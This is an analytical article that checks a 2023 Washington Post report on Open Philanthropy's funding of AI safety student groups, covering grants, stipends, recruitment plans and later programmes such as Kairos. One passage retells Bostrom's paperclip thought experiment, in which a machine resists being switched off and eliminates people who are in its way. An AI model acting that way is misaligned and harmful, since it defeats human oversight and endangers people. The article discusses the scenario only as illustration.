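# The Washington Post on Elite Universities, Effective Altruism and AI Existential Risk

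## What The Washington Post reported in July 2023

The Washington Post published Nitasha Tiku's news article *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* on 5 July 2023. Tiku reported that wealthy technology donors were paying to recruit students at leading universities into work on preventing an AI catastrophe. Stanford was her main example. The largest funder in her account was Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025), a foundation that gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Anchorage Daily News reprinted the article.

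Tiku wrote that donors such as Elon Musk, Sam Bankman-Fried and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn had worked to bring fears of rogue AI from the margins of the industry into the mainstream. More recently, she wrote, philanthropists had begun recruiting "an army of elite college students" to put that fear ahead of other threats.

### The ideas behind the story

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to do the most good with the resources they have, often by estimating the expected value of each option. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving a thousand people has an expected value of 10 lives, so it ranks above saving five people for certain. In its early years, the movement mostly backed cheap ways to help the world's poorest people. Tiku recalled that it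 advised top graduates to take high-paying jobs and give the money away, for instance to buy mosquito nets for malarial parts of Africa.

The same arithmetic can lead somewhere much stranger. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, and a loss that large keeps a high score even after multiplication by a small probability. Longtermism raises the score again. Longtermists hold that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. (Tiku put it more harshly, as an idea of "extreme practitioners" who rank people millions of years away, possibly digital ones, above present suffering. The usual definition doesn't require that.)

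AI safety is work to prevent harm from AI, which in the student groups mostly means catastrophic harm from future systems. AI alignment is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Tiku described alignment as embedding human ethics in AI, which is slightly different, because a system could also be aligned with a tyrant's goals.

She illustrated how alignment might fail with the paperclip scenario, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous. In it, someone tells an extremely capable machine to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine acquires metal, then energy and factories, so that it can make more. It stops anyone who tries to switch it off, because without power it can't make paperclips. Eventually people are in the way. None of this requires the machine to be conscious or malicious, a point that Effective Altruism Concepts' *Existential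 risks from artificial intelligence* makes about the risk in general. Believers and sceptics disagree about whether anyone could build a machine that capable and would leave it with such a crude goal.

### A class on human extinction

Tiku opened with Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who had spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change and who considers himself "an apocalypse guy". Tiku wrote that in 2018 Edwards jumped at the chance to help develop a freshman class on preventing human extinction with Steve Luby, an epidemiologist. According to The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* (2020), however, Luby approached Edwards in the summer of 2017, Edwards agreed within half an hour, and the two first taught the class in spring 2019. They had expected about 40 students, but almost 100 came, Stanford News' *Stanford course on human extinction and cognitive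 biases strikes a chord* (2020) reported.

The class covered pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI. Edwards told Tiku he had expected students to worry about AI's role in surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, problems he called "ultraserious". Some students were more concerned that a machine as smart as a human would destroy mankind.

By the second year, at least, this idea was part of the course itself, although a reader could conclude that the students brought it into the classroom. Edwards and Luby's syllabus *Preventing Human Extinction* (2020) has two lectures on AI, both by Luby, while Edwards lectured on nuclear weapons and the environment. For the first AI lecture, students read about killer robots and China's AI ambitions. The second was entirely about superintelligence, and the reading came from *Life 3.0* by the physicist Max Tegmark, including a chapter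 section titled "Prometheus takes over the world". Edwards's surprise may well have been real, and the first year's students may have introduced the idea.

Even the campus press described the AI threat inconsistently. Within two weeks in 2020, The Stanford Daily called it "uncontrollable" AI and then "misaligned" AI, and Stanford News called it "malevolent uses" of AI. Misalignment is a worry about the machines rather than the people using them, a difference Edwards was unprepared for.

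The class led to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which Luby and Edwards lead. Tiku reported that SERI had received more than $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy and supported student research in AI safety. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020) describes the May 2020 launch in more detail. Luby recalled that the interest in the class surprised him and Edwards, and that "someone at Effective Altruism, maybe Kuhan" then got in touch, as did Open Philanthropy. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who was president of Stanford's EA club, helped design SERI's summer programme, which offered undergraduates $7,500 stipends for research projects. The programme received scores of applications on subjects such as nuclear policy, bioengineering and, "most of all, climate change".

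The crowd at Stanford came before the foundation's money, which matters for Tiku's claim, and in 2020 it was not mainly focused on AI. The shift to AI over the next three years therefore needs explaining, and Tiku explained it largely through one student.

### Gabriel Mukobi and the campus groups

Tiku reported that AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe in a year and a half, including Harvard, Georgia Tech, MIT, Columbia and New York University. Open Philanthropy's new fellowship, which pays student leaders up to $80,000 a year, funded many of the organizers. Earlier in the article, she wrote that the foundation had helped "dozens" of AI safety clubs around the country in the past year. She did not reconcile the two counts, though older clubs may account for the difference.

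Gabriel Mukobi, 23, had graduated from Stanford in June 2023 and was moving on to a master's degree in computer science. During the pandemic, as a sophomore on a gap year, he had cared about animal welfare and wanted to end animal agriculture. When he first heard the theory that AI could wipe out humanity, he found it hard to believe. Then he joined Stanford's EA club. By 2022, AI was advancing so fast that the warnings had begun to seem prescient. That summer he announced a new group, Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA), in a blog post with a plan to recruit many students and steer the most promising toward jobs in the field.

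In September 2022 Mukobi emailed Stanford's student lists about SAIA's seminar, which counted for course credit, and offered free boba tea to anyone who came to the introduction. He wrote that success with AI could bring "an amazing world free from diseases, poverty, and suffering" and that failure could bring extinction. Tiku noted that he mentioned neither EA nor longtermism, but did not say why. Mukobi's blog post *The Tree of Life* explains the omission. Stanford EA's organizers had split SAIA off that spring, he wrote, partly to reach suitable students "without the direct EA association". They also wanted to make room in the EA club for its other causes, because some people had complained that it seemed to be only about AI.

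### Bankman-Fried and Bostrom

Mukobi's post also warned of "reputational hazards", a phrase Tiku used to introduce EA's bad year. He meant only the awkwardness of building a public alignment group among people who think alignment isn't worth working on, but she extended the phrase to cover the AI safety movement's associations.

The article turns to Sam Bankman-Fried, one of EA's largest donors, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed in November 2022. Tiku had written about EA funding before. Truthdig's *The Grift Brothers*, an attack on EA published after the collapse, cited an earlier Post report of hers for the $255.8 million that Open Philanthropy had by then given to longtermist causes. In the 2023 article, she included Bankman-Fried as part of the movement's reputation and did not trace any of his money to SAIA.

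Bostrom has a closer connection to Stanford because SAIA had been handing out copies of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In January 2023 he disclosed an email he had sent to a futurist mailing list 26 years earlier, hoping to do so before somebody who was searching the archive did. In it he asserted that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur to illustrate how others might hear the statement. SAIA stopped giving the book away. Mukobi, who identifies as biracial, called the message "sus" but told Tiku that he saw it as Bostrom's failure and not the movement's.

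Tiku wrote that Bostrom "apologized for the slur but little else", which is about half right. In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom repudiated the whole message and wrote that it did not represent his views "then or now". But the old email also made a factual claim. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* quoted him as thinking it "probable" that Black people have a lower average IQ. The apology is evasive about that claim. Bostrom blamed unequal access to education, nutrients and health care for some disparities in cognitive capacity, but left it to others to debate whether genes play any role. Oxford University investigated and told him in August 2023, a month after Tiku's article, that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere.

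### After ChatGPT

Discussion of AI safety grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning (the method behind today's AI), signed an open letter that urged the industry to pause. Mukobi emailed the student lists again to tell them that everyone was starting to notice, and linked each word to a different warning. In May Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the field, quit Google to speak about the dangers, and Mukobi heard students talking about AI safety in the halls of the computer science building. Tiku reported that a hundred students had by then completed SAIA's discussion courses. That was a good year for a new club, but a hundred students at a university of roughly 17,000 is far from the fixation described in the headline.

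The article ends more favorably toward AI safety than it begins. Luby seemed to find the arguments persuasive and had reordered his AI lessons to bring out the imminent risks. He said nobody had to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to have genuine concerns. Edwards still ranked climate change above rogue AI, but ChatGPT and its rivals had convinced him that there should be room for AI safety. He said a new postdoctoral fellow would teach alignment in the computer science department as "a regular Stanford class", with no students or outside experts in charge.

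That class was probably CS120, Introduction to AI Safety. Its creator, Max Lamparth, finished a doctorate in Munich in August 2023 and came to Stanford as a postdoctoral fellow with SERI and two other centres, according to Stanford's *Max Lamparth*. Luby and Edwards were among his advisers. The autumn 2024 timetable covers reward functions, adversarial attacks, interpretability and the supervision of advanced AI, with a guest lecture on AI ethics (Stanford, 2024). No lecture title mentions extinction. Luby and Edwards kept that subject for their own class, listed as COLLEGE 107 in Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Courses*. The programme for SERI's 2026 symposium included AI alongside nuclear weapons, biodefence and energy, so its remit is still broad, as it was in 2020.

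Mukobi complained to Tiku that Stanford lagged behind nearby Berkeley in alignment research. He later described himself on his website as a research fellow at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and an incoming doctoral student at Berkeley.

### How fair was it?

Tiku quoted Edwards, Mukobi, Luby, the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru, the Princeton researcher Shazeda Ahmed and Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine. She also drew on grant figures, Mukobi's blog post and emails, and a post by Holden Karnofsky, then the foundation's co-chief executive. Her evidence is thinnest on the students, because she described what "many" student leaders believe but quoted only one of them.

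*Washington Post article about EA university groups* (Lizka, 2023) summarized the article on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, the day it came out. The post invited reactions and drew five comments. Aaron Gertler of Open Philanthropy added context to the dollar figures and thanked Tiku for letting the foundation engage on several points before publication. James Herbert posted ChatGPT's verdict, which is worthless as evidence because it attributes to the article phrases, such as "legitimate field", that Tiku never used. Two readers commented on the tone. Nathan Young thought the piece "within tolerance" and even "pretty supportive". Jeff Kaufman read it as an attempt to get the facts right, placed its wording perhaps 40% of the way from unsupportive to supportive, and listed the words he meant.

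Some of Kaufman's examples are stronger than others. Tiku did write, in her own voice, that Silicon Valley had become "enthralled" by one vision of superintelligence, a word that suggests a spell more than an argument. She also called the danger "theoretical" and "purely hypothetical", but described the extinction risks that Edwards studied as "familiar". Kaufman objected that all extinction risks are hypothetical, since nothing has yet wiped out humanity, and he is right. But he went too far in calling Edwards's nearer-term worries about AI hypothetical too. He cited only autonomous weapons, while Edwards had also named surveillance and misinformation, which were plainly real by 2023.

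Kaufman disliked the suggestion that students were fighting rogue AI at the expense of other threats, but Tiku had grounds for it. Mukobi had moved from animal welfare to AI, and other students in Stanford's EA club complained that AI was crowding out other causes. Kaufman also called the Bostrom affair not really relevant, but SAIA changed what it gave to students because of it.

He had a better case on Karnofsky. In the same sentence as the foundation's decision to prioritize AI risk, Tiku mentioned that Karnofsky's wife and brother-in-law had co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Karnofsky (2016) announced that priority in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, five years before Anthropic existed. A newspaper writing in 2023 should disclose such ties, but they can't explain the earlier decision.

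His best example is the phrase "dorm-room musings accepted at face value in the forums", which is Tiku's wording, not a quotation from Edwards. It clashes with what she had reported two paragraphs earlier, that Edwards had found the forums work like a form of peer review, where authors revise their posts in response to comments. Edwards made a different but serious complaint, that the reviewers weren't academic experts.

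Neither reader brought up Tiku's handling of Mukobi's blog post. She quoted his plan to "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", which sounds like a standing policy of avoiding sceptical faculty. In the original, Mukobi made an exception for asking professors if the group could speak briefly at the start of their classes, and he limited the policy to the time before SAIA had "a more solid reputation". On 15 June 2023, three weeks before the article appeared, he also added a note at the top of the post warning that the group had "diverged significantly" from some of its first plans.

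## How Open Philanthropy's money reached student groups

The money for Stanford's existential-risk work came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy's staff looked for grantees and recommended them to Good Ventures, which made the awards. According to Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, the initiative received a two-year grant of $1.5 million in January 2021 for student fellowships, research, career development, a speaker series and faculty support.

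Tiku wrote that Luby and Edwards received more than $1.5 million "to launch" SERI. But they had launched it in May 2020, eight months before the larger grant, which Open Philanthropy said was to expand their activities. An earlier grant, from December 2019, could have helped with the launch.

The total is also a little low because more money reached SERI's summer students through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that handles funds for academic groups. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $210,000 for SERI's summer stipends, then $400,000 in June 2022, according to its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative General Support* lists another $630,000 for SERI's general support, though that gift may have come after the article. All of this adds up to $2.74 million, excluding the December 2019 grant.

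### Half a billion dollars

Tiku wrote that Open Philanthropy alone had put "nearly half a billion dollars" into a pipeline of talent to fight rogue AI. This is the biggest number in the article and the one most likely to mislead. It comes right after the sentence about an army of elite students, so readers would think that most of the money went on students.

Aaron Gertler of Open Philanthropy replied on the EA Forum that the $500 million figure was accurate for the foundation's total AI spending over eight years, if its EA and existential-risk grants are counted as partly about AI, which he thought was fair. But he said less than 5% had gone to student activities such as groups and courses. That is less than $25 million, so $500 million is at least 20 times too big as a figure for student recruitment.

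The half billion dollars is fine as a figure for the whole field. Tiku's list of what the money built includes think tanks, YouTube channels, prize competitions and research funding. Newcomers to a field do need somewhere to work, but paying an established researcher to do research isn't recruitment. "Pipeline" covers the full sum only if it means everything Open Philanthropy did about AI, and in that case the word shouldn't come directly after a mention of an army of college students.

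Gertler gave no breakdown of the 5%, but some of the grants are public. Open Philanthropy reported spending about $5,873,322 from 2022 to April 2024 on the University Organizer Fellowship, which paid student leaders of EA and rationality groups as well as AI ones. It also gave the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a local nonprofit, $550,000 for education and outreach to Harvard students, and made a separate grant of $151,678 for office space. With SERI's money, these grants total about $9.3 million, some of which probably dates from after the article. The list is incomplete, but the total is well below Gertler's upper limit.

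### What Karnofsky wrote in 2016

Tiku traced the pipeline back to a 2016 blog post by Holden Karnofsky. By her account, he wrote that focusing on AI risks offered little status or money. So the foundation set out to build a pipeline of young people who would enter top companies and "agitate for change from the inside".

The first part is a loose paraphrase. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky wrote that the fields of AI and machine learning gave researchers little cultural or institutional incentive to engage with the risks. In a longer Open Philanthropy document from the same year, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalled hearing that some AI researchers avoided the subject for fear of looking unserious. So Karnofsky did make the point about status, and arguably the one about money.

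Karnofsky's post doesn't include the plan to agitate inside companies. He did list "pipeline building" as one of five kinds of grant he expected to look for, meaning fellowships and other programmes to train people who understood both machine learning and its risks, but he didn't write about sending young people into companies. At that point he was mainly courting senior people. His team had asked 35 AI researchers for conversations and held 25, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs. He also worried that publicity about AI risk would lead to crude press coverage and premature regulation, which doesn't fit well with planning a campaign of agitation. Tiku may have been describing what the foundation did later, but a reader would think the whole plan was Karnofsky's.

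Karnofsky's family tie to Anthropic is relevant to the University Organizer Fellowship, though it can't explain the 2016 decision. Open Philanthropy began the fellowship in 2022, when Anthropic already existed and could hire people from the student groups. Tiku offered no evidence that the tie influenced any grant, but she would have done better to disclose it when discussing the fellowship.

### What student organizers received

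Tiku reported that undergraduate leaders got $14,500 towards health insurance on top of the stipend of up to $80,000, and that their groups could claim up to $100,000 a year in expenses. The $80,000 figure matches Open Philanthropy's offer of $45,000 to $80,000 a year for full-time undergraduate organizers in the US, with part-timers paid in proportion to their hours. But few undergraduates can organize full-time while taking classes. Gertler explained that the top rate was for a student who took a gap year to organize in an expensive city, and that most grants to organizers were far smaller.

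In a later description of the programme, Open Philanthropy explained that most of the grants went to people working 15 hours a week or less, and quoted $21 to $27 an hour for part-time undergraduates in the US. Someone who worked 10 hours a week for 30 weeks would get between $6,300 and $8,100. At 15 hours a week, the most would be $12,150. The older salary range, spread over a 2,000-hour working year, gives a similar $6,750 to $12,000 for the same 300 hours. So a typical organizer probably got about a tenth of the amount in the article, which is good pay for running a student club but not enough to live on.

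The health insurance figure seems to be a mistake, possibly from swapping two digits. Open Philanthropy's stipend was $14,050, including $4,050 to cover the tax on the other $10,000. Only people working full-time in the US could get it.

Open Philanthropy put the common range for group expenses at $2,000 to $40,000 a year. Gertler didn't dispute the $100,000 maximum but wrote that nearly all groups had much lower budgets. He offered as typical one American organizer's budget of about $7,500: $2,800 for food at events, $1,500 for books and other reading, $200 for digital services such as Zoom, and $3,000 for an annual retreat. The foundation chose the example, and the Harvard office grant alone was bigger than Tiku's maximum. But the common range in Open Philanthropy's *university group funding*, from 2025, was only $2,000 to $10,000, so $7,500 was probably a fair example.

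Tiku wrote "as much as" and "up to", so her readers knew that these were maximums, but they could not tell how rarely anyone received them.

### The universities

Open Philanthropy took applications from organizers at any college or university. The list of places where it had supported groups by April 2024 has about 120 entries, including a few duplicates. It includes every Ivy League university except Dartmouth, along with Stanford, Berkeley, Chicago, Oxford and Cambridge. It also includes Hunter College, Louisiana State University, the University of Utah, The Hague University of Applied Sciences, Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana and Lupane State University in Zimbabwe.

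"Elite" is a reasonable description of most of the American universities on the list, but it doesn't fit the programme as a whole. The list doesn't give amounts, however, so the famous universities may have received most of the money. It also mixes EA groups with AI safety groups, so a university's presence on it doesn't mean anyone there was recruiting students to work on AI.

### Why the foundation paid for AI groups

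Before 2022, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports EA groups, ran the main funding programme for student organizers. Open Philanthropy replaced that programme with a broader one that also covered groups on AI safety, existential risk, rationality and forecasting. Asya Bergal and Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy explained why on the EA Forum in summer 2022. Zabel had also investigated the $1.5 million grant to SERI.

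Zabel wrote that most people working on longtermist projects had arrived through EA-style philosophy, and had then worked hard to build the same route for others. She doubted that anyone starting afresh would choose it. She argued that if AI might plausibly wipe out humanity within a hundred years or so, preventing that is obviously good, "no fancy philosophy needed". Someone who would never join an EA club might still want to help. Groups also tend to do best when their organizers know and love the subject, and some potential organizers cared much more about AI than about EA.

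Appearances also mattered. People associate EA with cost-effectiveness and the global poor, so an EA club that pays its leaders well invites awkward questions. AI safety is associated with the tech industry, where high pay is expected, and an AI safety club doesn't imply that it is the best use of money. Mukobi had similar reasons for separating SAIA from Stanford's EA club that year. A student could fairly find this a bit evasive, because the money still came from Open Philanthropy's longtermist budget, though Bergal and Zabel did publish their reasoning publicly.

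Bergal's first requirement was that organizers be "truth-seeking and open-minded". The next requirements, in order, were a strong understanding of the group's subject, or at least an awareness of gaps in that understanding, enough social skill not to put people off, and genuine care for the group. Ambition was an advantage but not a requirement. Bergal considered ambitious organizers with a weak grasp of the ideas riskier than unambitious ones, since they could misrepresent the ideas to more people. Bergal also preferred a small core of members having serious discussions to a constant effort to attract more. The requirements were looser in remote places where few people had come across the ideas and a better organizer was unlikely to turn up soon. By then the foundation had offered funding to 47 of the 78 organizers it had evaluated directly, or 60%.

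Zabel acknowledged in the post that generous pay might attract mercenary applicants, who could leave for a better offer or quietly use the group for something else, and that the foundation had little capacity to check on them. Zabel weighed these risks against the many stories of promising people who had turned away because the pay was too low. The foundation's surveys had also found that many people in the field credited a student group with setting them on their path.

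Zabel also roughly estimated that raising an organizer's pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be cost-effective if it made the group 5 percentage points more likely to be very strong instead of average. For one organizer working 300 hours a year, the raise costs $4,500, and dividing that by 0.05 gives $90,000 for each extra very strong group. That is a lot for one good student club unless the foundation places a very high value on the work its members go on to do, and Zabel made clear that it did. She called the higher pay an experiment worth trying for a few years.

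Two of the other worries turned out to be important. One was that the spending might look frivolous. The other was that Open Philanthropy, which gave these groups money but no mentoring, would support them too little.

### The end of the undergraduate stipends

The experiment lasted about two and a half years. In December 2024, Open Philanthropy (2024) announced that it would stop taking applications from EA groups and stop offering stipends to any new undergraduate applicants. The EA groups went back to CEA. AI safety groups could still get their expenses covered, and graduate students and full-time non-student organizers could still get stipends.

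Open Philanthropy had surveyed the organizers it funded and found that, on average, the stipends had made them more motivated, more effective by their own estimate, and willing to work longer hours. Some could not have organized without one. But organizers also reported that other students often had a mildly to moderately negative view of the stipends, or said they avoided mentioning the stipends to others. Paying undergraduates for this kind of work was unusual in other fields too. The foundation decided that students with unconventional ideas to explain shouldn't also have to defend their pay. It called the decision difficult and said that its view of the groups' value hadn't changed.

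Bergal and Zabel had foreseen this optics problem. In 2022 they had preferred to explain unusual decisions rather than avoid them for fear of disapproval, but now the foundation yielded to concerns about optics. Tiku had made the $80,000 famous, but the announcement cites the surveys and doesn't mention her article.

Some readers thought ending the stipends was a mistake. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind the forum LessWrong, argued that making less cost-effective grants to look frugal wastes money, and that a club devoted to cost-effectiveness would now have an even harder time explaining itself. Another commenter replied that almost every other student society runs on volunteers and that paying organizers had weakened the groups' appeal to altruism. That seems the better argument, since a group that exists to attract people should care whether its pay puts them off. It is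 harder to answer the objection that, without stipends, students with family money can afford to organize and build a career in the field, while students who need a job often can't. The commenter suggested keeping stipends for those in financial need, which would have met much of this objection at little cost. Open Philanthropy's announcement included no such exception.

### Kairos takes over

In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed what remained of the programme and handed most university AI safety groups to Kairos, a nonprofit founded in mid-2024. The stated reason was that organizers needed more active support than the foundation could give, which was the other worry from 2022. Kairos was already a grantee, and Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project* lists a grant of $886,285 from October 2024 for advising, workshops and mentorship for AI safety groups.

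Under its Pathfinder programme, Kairos promised each group an initial $500, then longer-term funding based on a budget that the organizers would draft with an experienced mentor. It expected to fund groups at about the same level as before. Only selected graduate students could receive stipends, so undergraduates would not be paid. Under the old programme, Open Philanthropy had generally paid stipends as a lump sum. For groups without their own legal entity, the money would go through BERI, which had earlier handled SERI's summer stipends, and organizers would spend it with a card that had a spending limit. A student who joined in 2025 was therefore offered very different terms from those Tiku described.

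The number of groups kept growing anyway. In autumn 2025, Kairos had 65 Pathfinder fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries. In a job advertisement about a year after its founding, Kairos wrote that the network had grown from a few dozen groups to nearly 100 and that it had distributed more than $1.4 million in grants, or roughly $14,000 a group. The groups clearly didn't depend on paying undergraduates, but their growth doesn't prove that the stipends were useless, because interest in AI was rising quickly at the same time.

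Kairos (2026) announced $50 million over two years from Coefficient Giving, the new name for Open Philanthropy. If Gertler's 5% figure is right, that is at least twice what the foundation had spent on all student activities in the eight years before Tiku's article. Not all of it is for student groups, since Kairos also runs a large research mentorship programme, workshops and a residency, and plans an incubator for new organizations. Pathfinder had grown from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100. Kairos had grown from three staff in January 2026 to 12 by the announcement, and planned to pay regional organizers to look after several groups each.

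The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds, counted groups at only 37 of the 100 top US universities in 2026 and set out to find founders for the rest. Its priority schools include Duke, Penn, Johns Hopkins, Williams and Swarthmore. New York University is also on the list, although Tiku named it in 2023 as a campus with an AI safety group, so that group may not have lasted. Student groups can disappear when their founders graduate, which is one argument for paying staff to start new ones. The list also includes large public universities such as Ohio State and Penn State, and two historically Black institutions, Howard and Spelman. Even so, "elite" describes the recruiters' stated targets in 2026 better than the places Open Philanthropy had funded by 2024.

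Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that Coefficient Giving's next wave of funding depended on AI companies' stock-market listings. If so, AI safety funding will depend partly on how much investors will pay for shares in those companies.

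## How the student groups recruit, teach and place members

Student organizers spent Open Philanthropy's money mostly on food, books, retreats and their own time. Mukobi explained the purpose of this spending in his 2022 plan for SAIA. He borrowed heavily from Michael Chen at Georgia Tech and Alexander Davies at Harvard, so the plan is a fair guide to what other groups were trying to do.

### From free food to a job

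When Stanford's EA club advertised an AI speaker on the student email lists, people the organizers had never met came to its Monday dinners. Some of them knew about the club's introductory EA course and had chosen not to apply. Committed members had read enough to think AI was the most pressing issue in the world, but they didn't feel they had the skills or opportunities to do anything about it. Mukobi wanted a separate group that could recruit the newcomers and help the committed members find work on AI.

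He listed seven assumptions. The first three were that alignment was short of talented people, that universities had many students who would be good at it, and that many of those students weren't working on it only because they had never come across it. He also assumed that EA groups were the wrong place to reach them, since people don't need an EA mindset to work on AI. He thought other students already cared but lacked the skills, the confidence or a mentor, and that one-to-one meetings and announcing their goals to each other would help them. University careers offices hold most of the same beliefs. The riskiest assumption is that students mainly need to hear about the problem.

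Mukobi drew the plan as a tree, with the wider student body as the soil. SAIA would email the university's lists and write to student groups in AI, policy and entrepreneurship early in the term, before people's schedules filled up. Anyone who came to the introductory session would get free food, a free book and a short talk on AI risk, followed by a discussion and a sign-up sheet. In his draft invitation, Mukobi wrote that there was "a lot of evidence" that advanced AI would turn out badly by default. He marked the wording as a placeholder, but it is an odd way to advertise a reading group, since much of the reading is about whether AI will go badly by default.

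Reading groups were the foundation. Most members would follow AGI Safety Fundamentals, an existing course of readings on alignment, or its sister course on governance. Mukobi expected many to discover they didn't want to work in the field and thought that was fine. He worried more about losing good people because they were bored or had a busy week. So organizers would send reminders a day or two ahead, have everyone post a question where the others could see it, and bring snacks.

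Students who finished, stayed interested and seemed promising to the organizers would become core members, the trunk of the tree. An organizer or someone in the field would meet each of them regularly, up to once a week. Members would also work side by side in weekly sessions, pledge to finish particular tasks, and go on invitation-only retreats. Organizers were supposed to stop sorting students at this point, and Mukobi promised core members that "we are going to do everything we can to get you an impactful job". Members who got one would become the branches, mentoring current members and telling them about job openings.

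Mukobi also estimated that one organizer working ten hours a week could lead two reading groups of eight students (four hours), hold five half-hour meetings with core members (two and a half hours) and run an event (three and a half hours). Four organizers could lead groups for 64 students and meet with 20 core members. At the part-time rates Open Philanthropy later quoted, paying all four for 30 weeks a year would cost between $25,000 and $32,000. He thought that a few talented recruits a year would easily justify the expense.

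His main measure of success was how many students SAIA "counterfactually" moved into alignment work, meaning students who would otherwise have done something else. That is the right measure, but the number is very hard to determine.

How much of the plan the group followed is unclear. In his June 2023 note about the group's departures from it, Mukobi called SAIA's first year "quite successful" and invited readers to contact him for an update. The reading groups, at least, seem to have run at about the planned size. Two rounds of 64 students would make 128, and Tiku reported that 100 students had completed the discussions by the summer.

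### The "unaligned" professors

Tiku quoted Mukobi on avoiding "unaligned AI professors" but left out his time limit and his exception for short class announcements. She did give his reason, the group's reputation, though she paraphrased it as the risk of working in a field "some consider sketchy".

She also left out how Mukobi meant to earn a better reputation. Members would publish at mainstream machine-learning conferences, and SAIA would try to become part of SERI or the Stanford Center for AI Safety, an established research group. He also listed the opinion of AI professors among the criteria by which SAIA should judge itself. These plans suggest that he didn't intend to hide from the faculty permanently. By July 2023 SERI was sponsoring a student group, according to the article that the Anchorage Daily News reprinted, so he probably got at least part of what he wanted.

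But some of the omitted words make the policy look worse. Mukobi wrote that SAIA might keep avoiding the professors until the divide had narrowed between people working on alignment and people working on AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful), which could take decades. His reason was also about how SAIA would look to the professors, not whether they might be right. Students would hear the case for alignment, take a course in it and receive career coaching before the group sought out any faculty who thought the case was wrong. Those students were the people least able to spot a mistake in the readings. Inviting one sceptical professor each term would have caused SAIA some embarrassment at most.

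### A year at Georgia Tech

The AI Safety Initiative at Georgia Tech, a campus Tiku named, has sought out professors. Khire, yix and colleagues report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that the group's leaders met about eight new ones during the year. At least six faculty members agreed verbally to contribute to a research centre, and the dean of computing gave it the go-ahead.

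The group's main offering is what it calls a fellowship, a six-week reading course with a technical and a policy version. Applications and approximate acceptances for 2025-26 were:

| Course | Applied | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn, technical | 150 | 58 |
| Autumn, policy | 94 | 22 |
| Spring, technical | 88 | 68 |
| Spring, policy | 27 | 21 |
| Total | 359 | 169 |

The group accepted a third of applicants in the autumn and more than three-quarters in the spring. Only 70 of the 169 were undergraduates, while 72 were master's or doctoral students and 27 weren't students, which doesn't fit very well with Tiku's description of an army of college students.

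Over six weeks, technical cohorts shrank to about half their starting size and policy cohorts to 85%. If those rates held all year, about 100 people were still attending at the end. Some fellows stopped doing the readings, while others were extremely engaged.

Khire and colleagues also report that more than 15 members moved into paid fellowships or full-time jobs. Dividing that count by the 169 students wouldn't give the share who go into AI safety work, because the two numbers describe different people. The 15 found places during the year, and some of them had almost certainly joined earlier. Parv Mahajan, one of the group's success stories, was already helping to run it in 2024-25 and is now chief of staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Some of the 169 won't look for a job until they graduate. The count also mixes jobs with temporary fellowships, and the organizers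 themselves called 2025-26 an outlier year. To measure how many students go into the field, the organizers would have to follow everyone they accepted in one semester for a few years.

Mukobi had hoped to keep most people who got past the reading group, but Georgia Tech's group hasn't managed that. About 40 people joined its intensive course in engineering skills for alignment research, and only two still work with the group. The others may have continued elsewhere, but the organizers scrapped the course, concluding that a demanding curriculum fails without a lot of personal contact. Student research went only a little better. The organizers mentored six projects and expect two to produce publishable work. They then encouraged fellows to devise their own projects and offered to help them find outside mentors, but nobody followed through.

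Talking to people individually worked better. The leaders hold about four one-to-one meetings a week with newcomers, and they credit these with three major successes. Mahajan became an organizer within about a week of a chance dinner. Glenn Matlin, a doctoral student in computer science, came to discuss his research and later joined MATS, a research mentorship programme that Stanford students had started. He told Georgia Tech's news service that the group's fellowship had also helped him apply. The organizers now advise other groups to invest in a few exceptional people instead of trying to reach many, which is nearly the opposite of Mukobi's first step.

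### Changing careers or finding the already interested

According to Khire and colleagues, almost everyone in the group who had completed a competitive fellowship, or seemed likely to stay in the field, "expressed interest in AI safety early on". If that means before they joined, the group mostly found people who were already interested. If it means in their first few weeks, the reading course may have started the interest. Either way, hearing about the problem wasn't enough for most students, because the group told a great many people about it and only a few pursued it.

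Open Philanthropy's surveys are more favourable to the groups. Bergal and Zabel reported that people working on the projects the foundation valued most gave EA groups 6% to 7% of the credit they assigned to EA-related sources for their careers. Student groups received between two-thirds and three-quarters of that, or 4% to 5% of the total. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) reports that in a later survey, from 2023, a quarter of 329 respondents named a university group among the four biggest influences on their careers. This was the most common answer, followed by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, with 20%.

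The figures of a quarter and 5% are compatible. If a quarter of people each gave student groups a fifth of the credit, and everyone else gave them none, the groups would receive 5% of the credit overall.

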